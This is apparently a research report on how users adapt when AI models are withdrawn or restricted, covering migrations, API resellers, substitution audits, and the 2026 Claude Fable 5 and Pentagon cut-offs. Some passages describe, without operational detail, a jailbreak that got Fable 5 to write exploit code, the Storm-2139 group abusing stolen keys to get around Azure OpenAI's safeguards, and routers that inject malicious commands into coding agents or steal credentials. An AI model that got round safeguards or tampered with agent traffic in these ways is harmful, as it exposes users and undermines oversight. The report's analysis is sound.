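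Longer notice seems to reduce late migrations, but the evidence is limited. Anthropic gave between 60 and 114 days' notice, and 89% of migrations from its models were late. OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants API, and 13% were late. In Kim's statistical model, doubling the notice reduces the odds of a late migration by 60–65%. But there were only 13 retirements to compare, and the Assistants API was unusual because developers had to rewrite their code to leave it. OpenAI gave six months' notice for an early vision model, and 97% of those migrations were still late.

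Few of these projects were built to switch easily. The migration changed source code in 94% of cases, which Kim takes to mean that developers had written the model's name directly into the program. Only 3% of migrations occurred in projects that already sent their calls through a gateway, a router or some other layer that hides the differences between providers. Another 4% added such a layer, and the remaining 93% only changed the model's name.

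The projects that already had such a layer were no quicker to migrate. Before Kim's correction, 70% of their migrations came after shutdown, against 72% for projects without one. This comparison rests on 115 commits, so it could miss a moderate difference. An automatic fallback may also have kept some applications running, so that their developers had no reason to hurry and users lost no service. The data can't distinguish those cases from neglect.

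When models were retired, around 70% of the 2,236 commits that named a new model stayed with the same provider, 16% added a second provider alongside it, and 8% moved to a different one. Projects that had already been through one retirement were no less likely to be late for the next one.

These figures come from public code, much of it probably from small projects, and from developers who mentioned the retired model in their commit messages. Businesses with paying customers may prepare better. Abandoned applications left no commit, so they aren't counted. More importantly, labs had announced these retirements and usually offered a successor that worked with the same account and key. A sudden halt would give developers no time to prepare, and if it covered all of a lab's models, they couldn't switch to another model from the same lab, as most did here. The 8% figure is therefore weak evidence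 of how many would change provider if they had to.

The study suggests that repairs by hand can take months. Only 9% of the late migrations came within a week of shutdown, 27% within a month and 55% within three months. Urgent repairs were presumably faster. After some of Anthropic's short-notice retirements, developers made 25 times as many fixes in the first week as in a typical week beforehand. An AI coding assistant was listed as a co-author on 43% of the matched commits, so a halt that also disabled those assistants might slow repairs.

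### Using several providers

Surveys of businesses are much more reassuring, but most come from companies with an interest in the result. Datadog found that over 70% of organisations in its data used three or more models, but an organisation that used only OpenAI's large, medium and small models would count. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026), in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, surveyed 100 large companies for Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI. They found that 81% used three or more model families, which is a better sign of variety, although this included models that companies were only testing.

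Okta, which manages employees' logins, examined records from more than 20,000 organisations and found that most used more than one company's AI products in June 2026. Its data cover ready-made tools such as ChatGPT and coding assistants, but not the model calls inside a company's own software. Employees who have two chat tools can switch between them fairly easily, but that doesn't help an application whose code names a single model.

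Companies often acquire several AI providers by accident. IBM Institute for Business Value's *The calculus of AI sovereignty* (2026) reports a survey of 1,000 executives, of whom 45% had two or three AI vendors and 28% had four or more. The main reason was divided organisations, followed by geography and regulation, and a deliberate effort to reduce risk came last. Most of the executives (71%) still expected difficulty switching their main vendor, and 81% thought a seven-day outage at that vendor would have severe or critical effects. IBM benefits from these worries because it sells products meant to reduce such dependence.

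Executives who have not tried to switch AI vendors may be too confident that they can. *Nearly 3 in 4 enterprises say losing AI vendors would disrupt core business operations* (Flanigan, 2026) reports a survey of 542 American executives for Zapier, which sells software that works with many models. Of those surveyed, 89% believed they could change vendor within a month. Two-thirds had already tried to switch, and 58% of those said the attempt had failed or taken much more effort than they expected. Only 44% used several vendors to spread risk, and 42% had contingency plans.

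Few teams actually changed provider, at least until recently. In a mid-2025 survey by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, 11% of teams had changed provider in the previous year and 66% had moved to a newer model from the same provider, according to BigDATAwire. This fits Kim's finding that most developers don't switch.

A company can use several providers and have no failover between them. Suppose its programmers use Claude, its customer-service software uses GPT and its marketing team uses Gemini. It would count in surveys as a user of three providers, yet a halt at any one lab would stop one department's work. To protect the customer-service software, the company would need an account with a second lab and permission to send customers' data there. It would also need prompts and tools that work with the second model, a high enough rate limit, and code that detects the failure and switches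 models.

Even then, some faults appear only under load. When Pandey and Singh ran 100 conversations at once, simultaneous failovers corrupted the data that their system shared between conversations. Some companies get regular practice at failover because their software already sends occasional requests to a second provider after everyday rate-limit errors. But those requests are few and the main provider soon returns, whereas a halt might send all of a company's requests to the second provider for weeks.

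No published survey seems to have measured how many organisations have rehearsed the loss of a model. The nearest is a survey on recovering lost data, conducted for the backup company Keepit, in which 32% of IT and security leaders tested their recovery plans monthly and 52% doubted that the plans covered AI agents (Campus Technology, 2026, *Enterprises Say They Are Ready for Agentic AI Failures, but Few Test Recovery Often*). The share of business applications with a tested fallback to another lab is probably well below the 42% of executives who told Zapier that they had contingency plans. It may be higher than the 3% of migrations in which Kim found an existing layer for switching, because businesses have more to lose than the typical open-source project.

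## Resold keys and proxy access

Failover needs a second account, and some customers can't get even one. A lab may have closed their account for misuse, or it may not serve their country. Resellers send these customers' requests to the lab through other accounts.

In China, developers call such a reseller a transfer station. Qian (2026), in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, traced the suppliers and customers of these stations through desk research, public discussions and informal conversations. These sources are good evidence of how the trade works but weaker evidence of its size, which nobody seems to have measured.

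### The restrictions behind the trade

Anthropic does not sell Claude commercially in China. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reports that Anthropic also excludes companies based in Russia, North Korea and Iran, citing legal, regulatory and security risks. Some Chinese firms kept their access through subsidiaries abroad, so in September 2025 Anthropic barred any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies in unsupported regions. The rule covers these companies' overseas operations, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025), so a Chinese firm's Singapore office lost its access too.

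In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. Qian describes Claude as the first major consumer AI platform to check identity at this level. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* limits the checks to "a few use cases", routine integrity checks and other safety measures, so many users may never be asked for ID.

OpenAI also doesn't allow direct access to its service from China, Russia and Iran, according to *Real Money, Fake Models*, a study of unauthorised resellers by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026). Chinese law restricts the trade too, by requiring AI services to register and pass a security assessment. Qian found that most transfer stations skip these steps without punishment, although the risk grows with the size of the business.

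### Who sells what to whom

A transfer station runs a server outside China. The customer replaces Anthropic's address with the station's and pays in yuan through WeChat or Alipay. The server then works much like a lawful router. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that such services forward each request using a key from a pool of accounts they manage. Of the 17 services that Zhang and colleagues identified, 11 ran on free, open-source programs for pooling and redistributing access.

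| Seller | What it sells | Buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Account merchants | Accounts that can use Claude | Transfer stations |
| Transfer stations | Access to Claude, priced by the token | Developers, companies, makers of applications, secondary sellers |
| Secondary sellers | Smaller packages of the same access | Individuals, often on the shopping site Taobao |
| Some transfer stations, reportedly | Records of customers' requests and Claude's answers | Developers of other models, data brokers |

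According to Qian, stations usually charge one yuan for tokens that officially cost a dollar. At about seven yuan to the dollar, that is roughly 14% of the official price, and some charge 10% or even 5%.

Stations can sell access below the official price partly because they get it for less. A flat-rate subscription costs $200 a month but allows far more use than $200 would buy by the token, so a station can divide one among several customers. Other stations resell unused quota or discounts meant for companies and universities. Some accounts were bought with stolen credit cards and cost the station almost nothing, but Qian couldn't establish how common such accounts are.

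A station can also save money by supplying a cheaper model than the customer ordered, or earn more by selling its records. Several Chinese developers described stations that use cheap access to attract customers and make their real profit from the records. Qian considers systematic sales unverified, although collections of Claude's reasoning with no clear source circulate on Hugging Face.

At these prices, barred customers can pay less than permitted ones. The bar still hurts them, but mostly through weaker answers, lost privacy and sudden closures. The prices also imply that some buyers come for the discount and would stay with resellers even if Anthropic opened its service to China.

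### Why closing one seller leaves the trade in place

Almost nobody in the resale trade runs the whole supply chain. If Anthropic closes a proxy station's accounts, the account merchants still have stock and developers still want Claude. Qian found that a replacement proxy can be running within hours. To switch, customers only need to enter a new address and key.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese labs (DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax) made over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. They were collecting answers for distillation, which means training one model on the output of a stronger one. Anthropic found that labs get this access from commercial resellers, one of which was running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

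At 100 closures a day, Anthropic would have needed 200 days to close all of that reseller's accounts, even if the reseller had replaced none of them. In practice, resellers replace banned accounts. They also spread traffic across Anthropic's own service and cloud companies, so a ban works fully only if every host enforces it.

Bans still have some use. Anthropic traced all three campaigns to particular labs and caught MiniMax's while it was still running. A lab can recognise a pattern in tens of thousands of similar requests with a narrow aim. An ordinary programmer using a reseller is harder to spot because their requests look like any other programmer's.

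Bans also make the service unreliable. Four of the 17 resellers in the study by Zhang and colleagues had closed by the time the paper was finished, though the reasons are unknown. Some companies probably decide that resold access is too unreliable for their products. There is no published figure for how many barred customers give up, so it's hard to say whether Anthropic's rules stop most Chinese use of Claude or only a little.

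### Stolen keys

Some resellers take over existing customers' accounts instead of opening new ones. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a group it calls Storm-2139. Its members collected login credentials that Microsoft's customers and others had left publicly exposed, and used them to enter accounts on AI services, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. They changed what the services would produce and resold the access with instructions for making prohibited images, including sexual images of celebrities.

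This group divided its work much as the transfer-station trade does. Some members wrote the tools, others adapted them and supplied them to users at several levels of service and payment, and the users made the images.

Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a Virginia federal court in December 2024, and the court let it seize a website that the group relied on. In an amended complaint, Microsoft named four defendants, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and alleges that the Iranian defendant controlled stolen Azure API keys. Microsoft considers the seizure effective in disrupting the group. Its published evidence mostly shows group members arguing and blaming one another, which suggests the case alarmed them but doesn't measure how far sales fell.

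A stolen key works only until the victim notices and cancels it, so a reseller needs a steady supply. Thefts such as the attack on LiteLLM can provide one. In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) deliberately leaked an OpenAI key as a test, and it was used to generate 100 million tokens of GPT-5.4.

*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned on 24 November 2026 that it had seen more AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency attributed their lower cost to widely available hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". It did not separate attacks that used open models from those that used resellers. Closing down the resellers might reduce these attacks only slightly, because an attacker who can do the job with an open-weight model doesn't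 need a reseller.

### What resale can and cannot restore

A barred customer can use a reseller to reach a model that the lab still serves to others, but not a closed-weight model that the lab has withdrawn from every host. Requests for the withdrawn model would return an error from every account, even if the reseller had 20,000 of them.

A lab may withdraw a model from the public but keep it running for a few research partners. A key stolen from one of those partners would then restore access. The leak would probably be limited, because a lab can watch a dozen accounts far more closely than a million.

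A developer could also train another model on the records that resellers keep and reproduce some of a withdrawn model's skills. The lab can't recall those records, though if it withdrew the model because of one dangerous ability, ordinary programming records probably contain little of that ability.

### How a test detects another model

A customer who pays a reseller for Claude Opus 5 receives answers and a label with the model's name. The reseller controls both, so an outsider can detect an undisclosed switch to another model only by examining the answers.

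One method relies on models being bad at choosing at random. Asked to pick a number from one to ten, a model will pick some numbers more often than others, and which ones varies between models. If the official version of a model picks seven 70% of the time, it should pick seven about 35 times in 50 tries, and chance will rarely take the count below 28 or above 42. If the reseller's version picks seven only 20 times, the two versions almost certainly behave differently.

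The count can also suggest what share of requests went to another model. Let P be the official model's rate of sevens, R the substitute's rate and ε the share of requests the substitute answers. The reseller's overall rate is (1 − ε)P + εR. If P is 70% and R is 10%, an even split gives 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 10% = 40%, or 20 sevens in 50 tries. A third model that picks seven 40% of the time would produce the same count on its own, so auditors use several questions.

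Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, turned this idea into a test with five questions and 250 requests. They simulated selling each of 16 models under the name of each of the others, and the test detected most of the 240 swaps. For the four models whose costs they calculated, an audit cost less than five cents once the official answers had been collected.

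Such a test finds a difference in behaviour, which need not come from a different model. Miao and colleagues found that changing a model's instructions or settings could be enough to make it fail the test. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) developed a similar test based on random numbers and strings, and used it to compare hosts that offered the same model. It flagged 14 of 15 pairs, which they put down to technical differences, such as some hosts storing the weights at lower precision to save money. Customers may well want to know about these differences too.

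Tests can also miss a substitution. A reseller that recognises the test questions could send only those to the genuine model. If only a few requests go to another model, an auditor needs many more queries to detect it.

### What audits have found

Zhang and colleagues carried out the best-known audit of unauthorised resellers, whose services they call shadow APIs. In papers from two research conferences, they found 92 projects that used language models through an API, 21 of which used at least one unauthorised reseller. They then searched GitHub for the resellers' addresses and found 17 services used in 187 papers. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17.

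The researchers tested three of the services in late 2025, with eight models at each. In 11 of the 24 cases (45.83%), the answers looked more like those of a model other than the one advertised. In three more, the answers matched the advertised model poorly. When the researchers checked their method on services they had set up themselves, it wrongly flagged honest ones 3% of the time. At that rate, 24 tests of honest services would produce about one false alarm.

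The 45.83% figure is still a poor measure of fraud. In four of the 11 cases, the test matched the service to a larger or newer model than the customer had ordered, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. A dishonest seller is unlikely to do that on purpose, so the test may have confused related models. Two services whose "GPT-5" resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, were more suspicious, as was one whose GPT-4o-mini resembled the equally small Qwen2.5-7B.

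Even the GPT-5 cases are puzzling, because the two services scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a hard mathematics competition. A model as small as GLM-4-9B could hardly come that close. The services may have sent different requests to different models, or the test may have returned the nearest match because the real model wasn't on its list.

In the audit's most quoted result, the official version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% on questions from American medical licensing exams, while all three resellers scored about 37%. The identity test matched Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three services, so they were probably running the right model, although Qian cites the scores as evidence of model swapping. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers cut back or turned off the model's reasoning to save money. The almost identical scores might also mean that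 the three shared a supplier.

Across the 24 cases, price did not predict how much accuracy a customer lost. One of the services whose GPT-5 looked suspicious charged the full official rate.

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested more services and newer models in autumn 2026. They chose 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, ten charging less than the official price and ten charging the same or more. For each model, they prepared 25 questions that the genuine version could answer but cheaper models usually couldn't. They sent each question five times to the reseller and five times to the lab, and flagged the reseller if the gap in correct answers was large enough and unlikely to be due to chance.

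Seven of the ten cheap services had at least one model flagged, as did two of the ten others. If price made no difference, a gap this large would appear about 7% of the time (p = 0.07), which is above the usual 5% threshold. Wu and colleagues did not choose the services at random, and they added more after a trial run with cheap ones. The result therefore suggests, but does not establish, that cheap resellers are worse.

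Some of the gaps were very large. One cheap service answered 41% of the Claude Opus 5 questions correctly, against 100% for the official version, and did about as badly in a second round 11 to 18 days later. The researchers flagged six services in both rounds, but seven of the 35 service and model combinations they retested gained or lost a flag.

Wu and colleagues do not treat a flag as proof of substitution. One flagged service seemed to wrap each request in the instructions of a coding program, which added about 59,500 tokens and could have hurt the answers by itself. Another was no longer flagged when the researchers excluded questions that the model had refused to answer. A third service looks more like a case of substitution. It passed the first round, but in the second it sometimes treated the 2026 Super Bowl as still to come and at other times answered the same question correctly,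 so an older model may have been handling some of the requests.

Passing the test doesn't prove much either. The researchers simulated resellers that mixed genuine answers with those of a cheaper model. The test caught every case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 supplied a quarter of the answers, but only 4% of cases in which GPT-6 Luna supplied a quarter of the answers sold as GPT-6 Astra's. A reseller could therefore save a good deal of money by using a cheaper model from the same lab for some requests, with little chance of failing this test.

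Five services also reported far more input tokens than the official service did. For one question, the official service counted 36, while two resellers reported 4,416. The extra tokens might come from hidden instructions or false accounting. Wu and colleagues could check only one of the five against its account balance, and that one had charged for the extra tokens. A low price per token can therefore understate what the customer pays.

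### Resellers that tamper or steal

A reseller also has to read each request to forward it. Encryption protects the connection on either side, but the whole exchange is plain text inside the reseller's server. As *The Proxy Knows Too Much* points out, this matters most for coding agents, which run the commands the model returns. If a reseller changes a command, the agent runs the altered version with the developer's permissions.

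Liu and colleagues looked for such behaviour in 428 routers. They bought access to 28 through Taobao, Xianyu (a second-hand site) and independent web shops, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. One paid router and eight free ones, about 2% of the total, inserted malicious code into the answers. Seventeen routers touched cloud credentials that the researchers had planted as bait. One router took cryptocurrency from a wallet after receiving its private key.

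Wu and colleagues found no inserted code in 3,332 answers from their 20 services. The two results are compatible, because if 2% of all resellers insert code, a sample of 20 has about a two-in-three chance of containing none. Their test requests also involved no real credentials and ran no commands, so they would have missed a reseller that inserts code only when there is something to steal. They did find four services that returned requests to use a tool when the customer had turned tools off.

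Even an honest reseller can expose its customers if it buys from a careless or dishonest supplier. Liu and colleagues set up poorly protected decoys and waited for traffic. The decoys handled 2 billion billed tokens and exposed 99 credentials from sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In 401 sessions, the agent was already running without asking for approval. Anyone running a real service in the decoys' place could have given those agents commands.

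During a halt, developers who have never used a reseller may take the first cheap offer they find because they urgently need a replacement, and connect it to an agent that can read their files. A 2% risk that matters little for one casual question is serious for a company that gives the agent its passwords.

### A halted model's name would probably stay on sale

The audits all compared resellers with a model that its lab was still serving, so they don't show what resellers do after a withdrawal. By inference, if a lab stopped serving a popular closed-weight model everywhere, some resellers would probably sell a different model under its name.

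A dishonest reseller could keep advertising a withdrawn model with very little change, because it already chooses which model answers and what label the customer sees. Some resellers appear to substitute other models even when the genuine one is available. Honest resellers would have to tell customers that the model was gone and perhaps refund them, and the scarcity might let dishonest ones raise their prices.

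Publicity would limit the deception, because experienced developers would hear that a leading model had been halted and suspect anyone who still claimed to offer it. Chinese developers already complain of models that seem "dumbed-down", and several websites now test whether resellers are substituting other models. Many customers would probably accept a substitute if the reseller disclosed it, especially at a tenth of the price. The deception would work best on people who use the model for easy tasks, where a cheaper model gives much the same answers.

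The tests described above would be harder to run after a halt, because they need official answers for comparison and the official service would be gone. Auditors would have only the answers they had saved beforehand. If the lab had withdrawn the model completely, auditors would know without a test that a reseller still advertising it was using a false name, but they might run one to find out which model had replaced it. If the lab was still serving a few partners, the saved answers would be an outsider's only way to tell a leaked account from a fake.

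An advertisement for a halted model is therefore weak evidence that people can still use it. A government that withdrew a dangerous model could find hundreds of offers online and wrongly conclude that its order had failed. If the government wanted to reduce total AI use, the same offers would be a bad sign even though they were false, because the sellers would be using other models to answer requests.

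## Two cut-offs of Claude in 2026

The US government cut customers off from Anthropic's models twice in 2026. In June, an export order led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models from everyone for nearly three weeks. In a separate dispute, the Pentagon spent seven months removing every Claude model from its systems, while Anthropic kept serving other customers. Most users found substitutes in both cases, but they had advantages they would lack if the whole lab stopped operating.

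### The export order of 12 June

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

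The government learned of this, and at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June Anthropic received an export-control directive. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from both models, inside or outside the United States. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

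The order barred only certain customers, but Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. A ban on one group can cut off all of a lab's customers if the lab can't tell who belongs to that group.

The withdrawal ended in stages. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a first group of users. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts that group at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July. The large cloud companies soon restored access too. *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (Classmethod, 2026) found the model working on Bedrock on 1 July.

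### How the withdrawal passed down the chain

Anthropic announced the suspension of both models on its status page at 8:50 pm Eastern time, three and a half hours after the order arrived, according to IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). At 9:26 pm, Amazon's cloud business told customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to both models for all users in all regions. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) has a copy of the notice.

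Some people could still use Fable 5 at that point. Simon Willison was testing it about once a minute through Anthropic's own API, and the log in his *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) shows the last answer at 9:57 pm and an error at 9:59. Anthropic later promised to re-enable the model on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, so all three had evidently stopped serving it.

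Companies that offered Fable 5 through their own products then suspended it too. GitHub suspended it throughout Copilot, its coding assistant, on 12 June (GitHub, 2026). Vercel suspended it for all users of its router, AI Gateway, and said it did so to comply with the government's directive (Vercel, *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway*).

Another router, LLM Gateway, had offered the model through both Anthropic and Amazon. Its notice, *Claude Fable 5 Access Suspended*, says the router closed both routes, returned an error to anyone who requested the model, and stopped using it as a fallback. The notice attributes the suspension to a "usage-policy matter" with Anthropic and doesn't mention the government, so customers could not have learned the real cause from it.

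Netlify, a web-hosting company with its own gateway, reacted more slowly. According to Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026), it acknowledged the failing requests more than six hours after Willison lost access. It marked the incident as resolved two days later, although Fable 5 was still unavailable.

None of these companies could have kept Fable 5 running by ignoring the order, whether or not it legally bound them, because no host was still serving the model. The routers' own suspensions mainly gave customers a clearer error message.

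APIYI, a reseller that got its supply from Amazon Bedrock, stopped selling Fable 5 at 10:25 pm Eastern time, less than half an hour after Willison's last failed request. In *claude-fable-5 supply paused* (2026), APIYI told customers that Amazon had paused the model at the source and that they could keep using Claude Opus 4.8 and other models.

Customers got different error codes for the same event, so how their applications recovered depended partly on where they had bought access. Anthropic's API returned 404 with a message telling users to switch to Opus 4.8. LLM Gateway returned 410, which means permanently gone. APIYI returned 500, the code for a server fault, with advice to try again. Hermes Agent would have switched models immediately after the 404 but retried first after the 500. Envoy AI Gateway's sample configuration would have switched after the 500 but not after the 404.

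There seems to be no record of a reseller selling Fable 5 during the ban, but nobody appears to have published a systematic search. About a day before the order, when Bedrock was having technical trouble, APIYI's *claude-fable-5 · AWS Bedrock 503 after 9 PM tonight* (2026) warned that suspiciously cheap offers of the "genuine" model elsewhere were usually unreliable. APIYI had a commercial reason to criticise its rivals, and it named none of them. It is not known whether resellers sold another model under Fable's name during those weeks.

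### What users fell back to

Opus 4.8 stayed available throughout, with the same account and key. Anthropic's API did not switch to it automatically, as the 404 message shows, so a program that requested only Fable 5 stopped working until somebody changed the model name. In Anthropic's apps, by contrast, new sessions opened with the user's default model or Opus 4.8, according to Claude Marketplaces' *Fable 5 launched, then the US government suspended it* (2026).

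Errors on Opus 4.8 hint that users rushed to it after losing Fable 5. Pingoru's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) reports that Anthropic recorded eight minutes of elevated errors on that model from 10:03 pm, four minutes after Willison lost access to Fable 5. But Anthropic gave no cause, and IsDown's incident list (2026) shows similar errors on Opus models in the days before the order. No published figure shows how many Fable users moved to Opus 4.8.

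Some sellers recommended other labs' models instead. Kilo's *You Don't Have to Use Fable and Mythos* suggested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, MiniMax M3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 Code, the last three of which are open-weight. Kilo sells a coding tool with access to more than 500 models, so it benefits when customers switch freely. Its comparison before the ban had found GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 similar in overall coding ability.

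Halting Fable 5 would do less for the government's purpose if these substitutes could do what it feared from that model. Anthropic tested several models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could identify the same ones, and every model it tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the flaw. If Anthropic's results are right, an attacker who switched to another model lost none of the capabilities shown in the report.

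Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. The government might also have worried less about the reported prompt than about a broader one that would unlock all of Mythos's hacking skills. Anthropic describes those skills as better than any other model's, so Opus 4.8 would not have been a substitute for them. For nearly three weeks, the withdrawal did remove that risk for the general public.

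The returning Fable 5 had a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. When the filter blocks a request, Anthropic sends it to Opus 4.8 and notifies the user, so model fallback, previously a way around the ban, became part of the safeguard. The filter also catches more harmless requests during routine programming, and *Fable’s Return and Fallout* describes user complaints that the model had become worse.

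### Testing the OpenRouter figures

*Quantitative Analysis* gives the most detailed account of traffic during the ban, using OpenRouter's daily data on input tokens for 446 models. It compares the week of Fable's release with the last full week of June. Between those weeks, Anthropic's weekly tokens fell from 5.95 to 5.63 trillion while the total rose from 29 to 32 trillion, so its share fell from 20.7% to 17.6%. The paper concludes that most of the lost share went to GLM, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese lab Z.ai, whose share it shows rising from zero to 6.7%.

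The figures are useful, but they don't support that conclusion well. Some of the analysis's dates are also wrong. GLM-5.2 appeared four days after the ban, on 16 June, not one day after, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, not 3 July.

The choice of baseline matters more. Fable 5 came out on the first day of the analysis's baseline week, so the 20.7% includes people trying a new model. The week before is a fairer baseline.

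| Week in June | All tokens | Anthropic's share | Anthropic's tokens | GLM's share as published | GLM's share, both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 (before Fable 5) | 24 trillion | 19.1% | 4.6 trillion | 0% | 1.8% |
| 9–15 (release and ban) | 29 trillion | 20.7% | 5.95 trillion | 0% | 1.3% |
| 16–22 (GLM-5.2 released) | 32 trillion | 17.7% | 5.7 trillion | 4.7% | about 8% |
| 23–29 | 32 trillion | 17.6% | 5.63 trillion | 6.7% | about 7% |

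Compared with the first week, Anthropic's share was down only 1.5 percentage points in late June, and its tokens were up about 23%. It was handling more work without Fable 5 than it had before the model's release. *Quantitative Analysis* calls Anthropic the only major company that missed the month's growth, but by the paper's own share figures, Google's tokens fell by about 7% over the same period, and DeepSeek's and Tencent's rose by only 2–4%.

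The zero for GLM is a mistake. The published shares seem to count only GLM-5.2, but the analysis's daily figures show that an older version, GLM-5.1, handled about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, or 1.8% of the total. The last column of the table adds the two versions together, with an estimate for one missing day.

The daily figures also weaken the case that the ban drove people to GLM. In the three days after Fable 5 became unavailable, GLM handled 42, 36 and 50 billion tokens, less than usual. Its traffic jumped to 262 billion on 16 June and 600 billion on 17 June, as Z.ai announced GLM-5.2 and released its weights. Two of the first three days fell on a weekend, and few Fable users would have settled for the older GLM, so some may have been waiting for something better. But a cheap new open-weight model would have attracted traffic even without a ban.

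By a rough calculation, at most about half of GLM's growth in June could have come from Anthropic. If Anthropic had kept the 20.7% share it held in the week Fable was released, it would have handled about 6.6 trillion tokens in the last week of June, 1 trillion more than it did. GLM's weekly volume grew by about 1.9 trillion tokens between early and late June, nearly twice that shortfall. The limit would be higher if Fable's popularity had kept rising, but three days of use are too few to tell whether it would have.

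The shares may come from incomplete data, which is another reason not to rely on small changes in them. The shares of the eight companies in the analysis add up to almost exactly 100% in the first two weeks, which leaves nothing for the many other labs on OpenRouter, and to 97% and 95% in the last two.

Data from Vercel's router provides a partial check. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports that Fable 5 received 22 requests for every 100 sent to Opus 4.8 during its four days on sale there. Anthropic's share of spending fell from 65% in May to 61% in June, close to its April level. Open-weight models grew from 11% of tokens in April to 29% in June and 36% in July, after Fable 5 had returned, so their rise began before the ban and continued after it ended.

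GLM-5.2 continued to grow too. The venture capitalist Tunguz later put its usage on OpenRouter at 495 billion tokens a day, up from about 300 billion in late June. Customers who came during the ban may have stayed, but the growth is equally consistent with people wanting the model anyway.

When Fable 5 came back to Vercel's router, its daily volume returned almost exactly to its level before the ban. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that nine in ten of the teams using it in July had not used it before. Vercel describes this as the work returning with different customers. This doesn't show that the early users left, because most teams had no chance to try Fable 5 in its first four days, and Vercel doesn't report how many of the original teams came back.

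Fable 5 was also a fairly small part of Anthropic's business. Tunguz cites data from Ramp, which manages companies' spending, showing that a month after launch Fable 5 accounted for 6% of Anthropic's tokens and 11% of spending on its models. Overall traffic figures therefore reveal little about what happened to Fable's users. Records of what each user requested before and after 12 June would show this, but neither router has published any.

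### How the Pentagon replaced Claude

The other case began as a dispute over contract terms. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon insisted on being free to use it for any lawful purpose. President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). On 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a supplier that threatens the security of military systems.

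Claude was unusually hard to replace then. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported a week earlier that Claude was the only model on the military's classified systems, where it ran through a partnership with the software company Palantir. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok were available only on unclassified systems.

Hegseth first told military contractors to end all business with Anthropic. The department later limited the ban to work on defence contracts, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). A contractor could therefore keep using Claude for its civilian clients.

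By 20 March the Marine Corps had decided not to use Claude in the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for analysing intelligence and choosing targets, a colonel told Rozouvan and Barton (*US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). Finding approved substitutes for classified work took longer. The Pentagon signed agreements with seven AI companies, including OpenAI and Google, on 1 May. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) lists them as replacements for Claude on classified networks. In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

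On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that all the work on Maven had moved "months ago" and that its users now had ChatGPT and Grok. A federal appeals court upheld the designation on 25 September (*US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, Reuters, 2026). By 5 October the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools (*El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, BBC News Mundo, 2026).

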